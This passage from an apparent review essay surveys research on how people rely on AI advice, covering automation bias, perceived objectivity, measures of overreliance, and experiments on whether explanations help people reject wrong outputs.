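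People gave the algorithm more weight even in the attraction task, though few topics are more subjective. They were predicting someone else's ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, which may have felt more like forecasting than expressing their own taste. Designers can present many personal questions this way. A dating app that shows "87% match" makes a question about affection look like one with a correct answer.

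### Faith in numbers

Numbers can impress people who cannot interpret them. In *The Who in XAI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots all took the same actions to cross a field of boulders and a river of lava and fetch food, but they explained those actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another announced what it was doing ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed five unlabelled numbers, such as 1.32998974.

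The numbers were the robot's estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Participants did not know this and could not have matched the numbers to the actions. The students had recently taken exams on the kind of learning the robots used, so they were better placed than most people to see that the list explained nothing.

Nevertheless, the students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions (p = 0.011). The people without a background in AI had less confidence in the robot with numbers and understood it less, but they did not consider it less intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues conclude, partly from participants' written comments, that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, especially the students.

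The robot that gave reasons ranked best overall. Numbers made one robot seem clever, but the students had no more confidence in it than in the one that announced its actions. Participants ranked their impressions without having to act on them, so the experiment doesn't show that unexplained numbers change decisions. It does suggest that technical training can make people read more into numbers than is there.

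### Discrimination that looks like consistency

Perceived objectivity can do the most harm when a machine treats groups unequally. In *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people were less likely to see bias in decisions that disadvantaged women or members of a racial group when an algorithm had made them than when a person had, even though the outcomes were just as unequal. Members of the groups that face discrimination showed the same tendency.

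Bonezzi and Ostinelli attribute the apparent objectivity of algorithms to a belief that they apply the same rules to everyone and ignore who is being judged. This is the old ideal of mechanical objectivity, and people who rely on it overlook the content of the rules. Suppose a hiring program deducts points for any gap in employment. It treats every application identically, but it will reject more women if more women have taken time off to care for children. Someone who sees only that the program is consistent may conclude that the women were weaker candidates. The researchers also found that people were less willing to act against possible discrimination when an algorithm was responsible.

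The perception of objectivity affects whether people challenge decisions as well as whether they accept advice. A rejected job applicant who believes the hiring program was impartial has less reason to ask for an explanation or to appeal, and without complaints the employer may not discover a flaw in the program.

### Cause or coincidence

Perceived objectivity can explain why people rely on machines only if learning that advice comes from a machine makes it seem more objective, and seeming more objective makes people rely on it more. Experiments with news articles have tested the first condition and part of the second.

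Waddell showed 820 people in the United States an article about the weather or the stock market. Some versions contained only data, while others added a contested claim, such as that high temperatures were evidence of climate change. Each version was credited to a human reporter for some participants and to an "algorithm reporter" for others. Participants rated the article and said how far they agreed that a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias.

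On average they disagreed, scoring 2.89 out of 7. Those who agreed more found the article slightly more credible. However, the algorithm's byline did not significantly increase agreement (p = 0.09), and people did not rate its article as significantly less biased, even when it made a contested claim. The human's article scored higher for credibility than the algorithm's, at 5.24 versus 5.04.

That difference appeared only when participants read instructions beforehand that identified the article's author. Without those instructions, at most 53% could later identify the author. Outside experiments, many people may not notice a label naming the author.

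In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found a similar pattern with short social media posts. They showed 233 people an accurate or inaccurate claim attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, the attribution made no significant difference to ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic gave more favourable ratings on all four. The attribution mattered only among those with the strongest belief, which the researchers found in an analysis they ran after seeing the main results.

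In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022), 477 people read an article for or against gender-neutral language in German. An AI label on the article had no overall effect on trust. People who strongly believed that machines are accurate and objective trusted the article more when it carried the label, while those with a weak belief trusted it less. Based on the reported coefficients, the label's effect changed from negative to positive at about 4.3 on the seven-point belief scale. The average participant scored 3.8.

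In one study, an AI label did not make people more open to articles they disagreed with, although the researchers had expected it to because an AI should seem to have no side. The label's only effect was to lower people's trust in articles whose argument they already agreed with. If readers had thought that an impartial source supported their opinion, the label should have raised their trust.

These studies measured people's belief in machines but did not change it, so they cannot show that the belief caused the trust. Some people may be more trusting in general, or tend to choose higher numbers on questionnaires. That would help explain why believers in the study by Jung and colleagues gave better ratings even though half the sources in the sample were human. Wischnewski and Krämer asked about the belief after participants had read the article, so an impressive article with an AI byline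 could have improved their opinion of machines.

The advice experiments have the opposite weakness. They show that a label can change what people do, because researchers randomly assigned the labels and kept the advice the same. But in the weight-guessing experiment, for example, Logg and colleagues asked participants about their confidence, their comfort with numbers and the difficulty of the task, not about how objective the advice seemed. Participants may have thought an algorithm would be better at arithmetic, which would be a judgement about accuracy. People's response to the model's mistakes in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests that accuracy matters a great deal.

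The evidence for a causal effect is therefore strongest for the perceived objectivity of the task, which Castelo and colleagues changed directly. Believing that a machine is impartial is clearly associated with trusting it, at least when people know they are dealing with a machine, but none of these studies separated that belief from the belief that machines are accurate. An experiment could separate them by giving everyone the same advice and the same record of the algorithm's past accuracy, but telling only half the participants that its owner profits from one of the answers. If that half gave the advice less weight, it would show that perceived impartiality has its own effect on trust.

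## Overreliance and reasonable reliance

People who think a machine is accurate have less reason to check what it tells them. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean the errors people make when they follow automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through.

People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a writer might accept a spell-checker's wrong correction (commission) or overlook a misspelling that the program did not underline (omission). An overreliance rate measures how often people accept wrong outputs, so it leaves out omission errors unless researchers treat the lack of a warning as an output meaning "nothing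 is wrong".

### Automation bias in simulated flight

Mosier and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. When asked to describe their decisions, pilots also tended to remember expected warning signs that had not appeared. People's own accounts of what they checked are therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

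In one study, trying to make some pilots feel more accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment on whether people would have made the same omissions without an automated aid. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight simulated flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail in either way and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

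| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid noticed almost all the same events, so the aid caused the omission errors. It still improved the total score, because students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it did not. If students had behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five, but more frequent failures would probably have made them more careful.

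*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment as the NASA report, but its abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, they did better on the events where the aid failed, but not overall.

Too much trust does not easily explain these errors, because students with the aid underestimated its accuracy. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in reporting events and in its instructions, but the students estimated about 82% for each. They still followed it when the gauges contradicted it. They may have watched the gauges less closely, although they did not follow the target any better. People can also see a contradictory reading and discount it, or look at it without taking it in.

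Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction (a commission error) or miss a problem the system did not flag (an omission error). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because people can check an instruction they receive but have no cue to check when an alert is missing.

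### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The experience figures in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

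| Group | Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in every group gave far fewer correct ratings when the system's suggestion was wrong. Experience offered some protection, particularly against suggestions that exaggerated how suspicious an image looked. The inexperienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

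The experiment had no group that read without AI, so it does not show how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated, that it made errors much more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The results show that radiologists can be susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in a hospital.

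The radiologists also rejected good suggestions. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% too. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced group rated about 62% correctly, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Only the very experienced group would then have gained by using their own judgement, and only by about one percentage point.

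The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" suggests. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI or a human expert. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers saw 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cases. These misses are omission errors of the kind Skitka found, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

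An AI system in real use can still do more good than harm. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also included in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

Dratsch suggested in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, and their results suggest that this may be difficult.

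### Tutors, laypeople and chatbot users

Knowing more about a subject does not always lead to better use of advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, which meant being specific and crediting effort more than talent. Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 20 with GPT-4's verdicts, 16 of which were correct by design. Other rounds included explanations.

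| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong without AI, on the kind of item the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The laypeople followed more wrong verdicts than the tutors but scored significantly higher across all rounds. The figures imply that, when shown the AI's verdict, tutors rejected about 21% of correct verdicts and laypeople about 13%. Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the laypeople, so their training gave them little reason to overrule the AI. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict.

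The experiment also shows why an overreliance rate can exaggerate the influence of advice. Without AI, people got about half of the difficult items wrong. The AI's verdict raised that share by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for laypeople.

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 students in China answered reasoning and information questions. Two of the three groups could then send ChatGPT up to three messages per question before giving a final answer. Students with ordinary access accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, though this may include cases in which a student already had the same wrong answer. Students who also completed a short reflection exercise before their final answer accepted 39.7%, and Ren reports that they did not simply reject everything ChatGPT recommended. ChatGPT was about equally accurate for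 both groups, so some of the wrong acceptances seem to have been avoidable.

### Trust without understanding

The experiments show that people accept wrong advice, but not that they should refuse advice they do not understand. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that an expert has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work, so even the experts had to rely on one another. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer than to think for oneself.

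This argument applies imperfectly to opaque AI. The 99 physicists collectively had the reasons for their result, and each could question the others. Perhaps nobody can state the reasons for a neural network's output, so a user who defers to its developers may be relying on people who don't have those reasons either. The developers may, however, have evidence that the outputs are usually right.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that such evidence can be enough. They were writing about computer simulations, which involve too many steps for a person to check. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that someone is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces true results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

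- tests of the program and comparisons with known results
- checks that the result holds under different assumptions
- the record of similar methods' successes and failures
- the knowledge of the experts who built and assessed it

Few users can evaluate this evidence themselves, so they depend on experts for it, as Hardwig's argument allows.

Alex John London applied similar reasoning to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Trials justify these treatments. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so London argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could harm patients. He wants developers to validate each system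 for a specific task and doctors to use it only for that task.

Accuracy helps patients only if people use the system. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It identified more cases than dispatchers did, and faster, but gave no reasons. In a randomised trial, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, but false alarms and poor training are also possible causes, and nobody has tested them.

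### When a good record misleads

A system's record shows how it performs under the conditions in which the record was collected. Rich Caruana and colleagues gave a well-known example in 2015. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept them alive. London's rule that a system be validated for its specific task would exclude this use, but a test on old records would not have revealed the danger.

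The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment faced a smaller change in conditions when a system that had given ten correct suggestions in a row began to err on 30% of cases. Unless they could detect the errors themselves, their early experience gave them reason to keep trusting it.

Experience with a system may not even give users a track record to judge it by. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge the overall error rate from them.

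An average can also hide a higher error rate in one group. If 90% of patients belong to one group, and a system is right for 97% of them and 77% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 95%. A patient in the smaller group would be wrong to rely on that figure. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program had predicted costs accurately, so testing those predictions would not have exposed the problem.

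In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that people must choose between accuracy and understanding. She argues that interpretable models often perform as well as black box models when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. One such model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again using three short rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that may use more than 100 pieces of information.

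The comparison with aspirin is weaker where an interpretable model performs equally well, because doctors had no equally good drug that they understood. Interpretability also lets people see rules they might object to, such as one that treats men and women differently. Rudin's argument has less force for language models, since nobody has built an interpretable system with comparable abilities.

### Whether machines face a double standard

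John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. Judges and doctors cannot describe the brain processes behind their decisions. They give reasons based on beliefs and goals, which may be incomplete or made up afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues think machine explanations should meet the same practical standard and need not reveal every internal step.

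The argument is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI only because its workings are hidden, but machines and people may still need different checks. One program may repeat the same error in thousands of courtrooms, whereas a biased judge affects the cases in only one. People know from experience how human judgement tends to fail, for example through tiredness, but a program can fail on a case that looks easy. People can also usually question a human expert and hold them responsible. These differences may justify testing machines more strictly and sometimes demanding more transparency, especially where testing cannot cover the conditions of use.

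### What makes trust warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues treat trust as an expectation that a system will keep to a particular "contract", such as giving accurate diagnoses or treating groups equally. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's actual ability to keep to that contract. In principle, researchers could test this by making the system worse and seeing whether people trust it less.

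Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system reasons in a way the person considers sound. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about its behaviour, such as test results or an expert's approval. Either can be warranted. For example, a patient who understands nothing about a diagnostic program may have warranted trust in it if independent tests led to that trust and bad results would have reduced it.

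The contract also limits what a good record can justify. Evidence that a loan program predicts repayment accurately may warrant trust in its predictions but not in its fairness. Trust in a system that is right 95% of the time can be fully warranted even though it will sometimes lead someone to accept a wrong output.

### A wrong acceptance and a bad policy

In the invented set of 100 decisions from the first section, the person who judged each output separately scored 77, with an overreliance rate of 75%. Someone who accepted every output would score 80, with a rate of 100%. If neither can do better at spotting the AI's errors, accepting everything is the better policy, despite its higher overreliance rate.

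A wrong acceptance is one decision that turned out badly, while a policy is a rule for when to accept AI outputs. A policy is bad if the person could have followed a better one with the same information. A researcher who knows the right answers can count wrong acceptances, but the person deciding cannot tell which acceptances are wrong.

Accepting only some of an AI's outputs can do less harm than accepting all of them, even if it leads to more errors. The selective person made 23 errors (15 wrong acceptances and 8 wrong rejections), while the person who accepted everything made 20, all wrong acceptances. The selective person therefore made 5 fewer wrong acceptances but 8 more wrong rejections, and would do less harm overall if a wrong acceptance were more than 1.6 times (8/5) as harmful as a wrong rejection. That could happen if the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and the person's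 wrong rejections mostly led to unnecessary tests.

Physicians may sometimes face a similar choice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians might have done better by deferring to GPT-4 more, but its score on written cases doesn't show that it would do as well with real patients.

### Measuring reliance by what it costs

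Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a method that distinguishes bad policies from bad luck. They define a person's reliance level only for cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree:

reliance level = probability (final answer is the AI's, given that the person's first answer was different)

To apply the method to the invented example, suppose the person initially agreed with the AI on 70 decisions, 60 of them right, and kept those answers. They disagreed on the other 30. Of these, 17 were ordinary cases, and the AI was right in 16 of them. The other 13 were unusual cases, in which the AI was right 4 times and the person 9 times. Anyone could tell an ordinary case from an unusual one, but nothing else indicated who was right.

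The best policy is then to follow the AI in ordinary cases and one's own judgment in unusual ones, which scores 60 + 16 + 9 = 85. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. They compare it with a baseline of 80, the higher of the scores for the AI alone (80) and the person alone (70). Even the best policy accepts 11 of the AI's 20 wrong outputs, an overreliance rate of 55% on the usual measure. In ten of those 11 cases, the person had independently made the same mistake.

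Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It equals the benchmark minus the best score anyone could achieve at the person's reliance level. Discrimination loss is the difference between that best score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

| | Selective person | Always follows the AI |
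|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which they followed the AI | 17 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Score | 77 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 85 − 85 = 0 | 85 − 80 = 5 |
| Discrimination loss | 85 − 77 = 8 | 80 − 80 = 0 |

The selective person followed the AI exactly as often as the best policy would, but in the wrong cases. The other person relied on the AI too much but lost less. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the difference between benchmark and baseline, here 5 points, to compare experiments with different tasks. The same method can measure losses in money or harm instead of correct answers, to account for some errors being more serious than others.

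In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. A later reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the best policy would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering a person's judgement as well as the AI's.

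The method requires people's first answers and an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have learned from each case. This is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a researcher who already knows the answers can find patterns that nobody could have used in advance. Guo and colleagues mainly used an optimistic estimate, which may exaggerate discrimination loss, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious one. They suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right, instead of adjusting how much they trust it overall.

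## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations might help people recognise when an AI is wrong, because bad outputs often have bad reasons. If a program recommends sending a patient home and its explanation shows that it relied on an outdated blood test, the doctor can overrule it. If explanations help in this way, people who see them should accept fewer wrong outputs than people who see the same outputs alone, without rejecting many more right ones.

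Many early experiments seemed to support this claim but could not really test it, because the AI was much more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including one on fake hotel reviews. Participants classified 51% of the reviews correctly by themselves and 75% with help from an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuades people to follow such an AI, even an explanation they do not read, will raise their scores.

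### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. Those who judged reviews earned more if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by always copying the AI.

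Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a test-preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than the AI's own score. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

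The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these book reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and learned to rely on it less.

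Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall. Doubting a recommendation only helps people who can then find the right answer. Participants still liked some of these explanations. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful when an expert had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence.

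### A model with nothing hidden

Highlighted words only approximate what a neural network does, so a defender of explanations could blame the results on their quality. That defence is not available for the experiments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, because some participants saw the entire model. It predicted apartment prices in New York with a simple formula:

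price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Some participants had no model to help them. The rest saw a model's predictions with a short formula, with a longer formula that used eight features, or with no formula. The predictions were the same for all of these groups, except for one unusual apartment. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, although a buyer who needs one bedroom would probably not pay that much for them.

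People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output most accurately, so by the definition Chromik and colleagues used, these people understood the model best. Yet they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw either formula corrected the model's price less than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results.

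Two further experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people estimated every price before learning about the model, those who later saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned some of their 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model's price. The warning led people to correct the price more, and among those who received it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

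The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. The formula contained everything needed to predict the mistake, but people first had to notice that one bedroom and three bathrooms was odd. The researchers had used the formula to predict the mistake when they designed the apartment. Transparency may therefore help a specialist who is looking for a model's weaknesses more than someone who has to judge one case after another.

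### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks. Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, though those experiments also differed in other ways. In a smaller meta-analysis from 2022, Schemmer and colleagues compared AI recommendations with and without explanations and found no effect on performance.

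Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explanations thus seem to raise trust somewhat without reliably improving decisions.

Explanations can affect decisions even when their average effect is near zero. Gains on right outputs may cancel losses on wrong ones, as they did in two of Bansal's tasks, or explanations may help with some tasks and hinder others. Researchers still lack a clear account of how explanations affect users' thinking and the outcomes that follow, according to a review of 107 experiments summarised in University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*.

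### Weighing effort against reward

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide whether to accept an AI's advice, check it or do the task alone by weighing the effort of each option against its likely reward, perhaps without being aware of it. Accepting the advice takes almost no effort but lets the AI's mistakes through.

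Suppose an AI gets one question in five wrong, a correct answer earns 50 cents, and anyone who checks finds the right answer. Checking then earns an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents more per question than accepting the AI's answer. If a check takes two minutes, many people will not bother. If an explanation cuts the time to ten seconds, more people will check. But if a correct answer earns only one cent, checking gains an average of 0.2 cents, and even ten seconds may seem too long.

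On this account, explanations often fail because using them takes about as much work as doing the task. Someone checking an explained answer to a reading-comprehension question still has to read the passage. Similarly, a list of the calories in each ingredient of a meal doesn't help much if the user has to estimate each figure to check it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, because they could vary the difficulty of the task separately from the difficulty of the explanation. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. If it gave an explanation, it showed a route to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

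| What the researchers varied | Participants | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of maze, with no explanation | 170 | Higher on medium mazes than on small ones |
| Highlighted route or no explanation | 340 | No clear difference on small or medium mazes; lower with the route on large ones |
| Highlighted route or written directions | 340 | Lower with the highlighted route on medium and large mazes |
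| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer, on large mazes | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

The small mazes were 10 by 10, and people could solve them so easily that a highlighted route saved them little work. The large mazes were 50 by 50. Tracing a highlighted route through a large maze is much quicker than finding a route, and on these mazes the highlighted routes also made people's final answers more accurate. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" contained the same route, but people had to follow them step by step, and overreliance was no lower than when people had no explanation.

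In an exploratory study, the researchers made the errors even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these routes accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so few people, the true rate may not be zero.

The last study measured how much people valued explanations. For each maze, 76 participants chose between a reward of 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller reward with an explanation as well. The smaller reward rose or fell after each choice, approaching the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. As the account predicts, people valued explanations most when the explanations saved the most work.

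The mazes suited the theory unusually well. The explanation for a wrong suggestion always contained a visible error. Little was at stake, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but an explanation from a loan model cannot make a wrong prediction about an applicant's future visible in the same way.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

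*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalises from this difference, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to a well-known class of computer science problems that seem very slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

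Checking an explanation may be enough to confirm an answer but not to rule it out. A route that reaches the exit of a maze without crossing a wall proves that the exit is reachable. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows not to rely on the explanation but still has to solve the maze, because another route might exist.

Most explanations in XAI research do not let people verify the AI's output. A list of the features behind a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again describes how the model reached its output, but it doesn't help a judge confirm that the arrest will happen. At best, the list reveals an obvious fault, such as a feature that should not matter. Fok concludes that an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the model's process, is largely irrelevant to individual decisions. For example, a valid route through a maze is equally useful whether the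 AI found it by searching or by luck. Faithfulness still matters to an engineer who wants to know how the system will behave in other cases.

Fok supports the rule by listing 29 results from earlier experiments and noting whether people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone.

| Type of result | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification, and people with AI help did better than either alone | 5 |
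| Explanation did not allow verification, and they did not do better | 21 |
| Explanation did not allow verification, and they did better, but did so without explanations too | 3 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok judged which explanations allowed verification after the experiments' results were known. This is easy to judge for a maze but harder for a written argument, and only some of the written arguments are in the successful group. Doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people catch many errors and still leave them less accurate than a very accurate AI.

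In Fok's view, explanations vary in how much they help people verify an answer. Highlighted words in a film review do not prove that the review is positive, but a passage from a trusted encyclopaedia may be enough to confirm a date. This suggests that chatbots could reduce overreliance by giving people evidence they can check.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Participants saw prepared answers, some right and some wrong, from an imaginary language model called Theta. The answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations gave details that supported the answer but did not claim to describe how the model had produced it.

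Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong answers. Readers can check an answer against a linked page, whereas an explanation without links may offer only more claims from the same model.

Both features also made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Sources in real chatbot answers may help less than they did in this study. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation that found many inaccurate citations and unsupported statements in the answers of AI search engines, and an experiment in which participants rarely clicked on links.

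People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. For example, a chatbot might answer "no" when asked whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo, then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. This finding is less certain than the others because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them deliberately.

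### Effort or automatic bias

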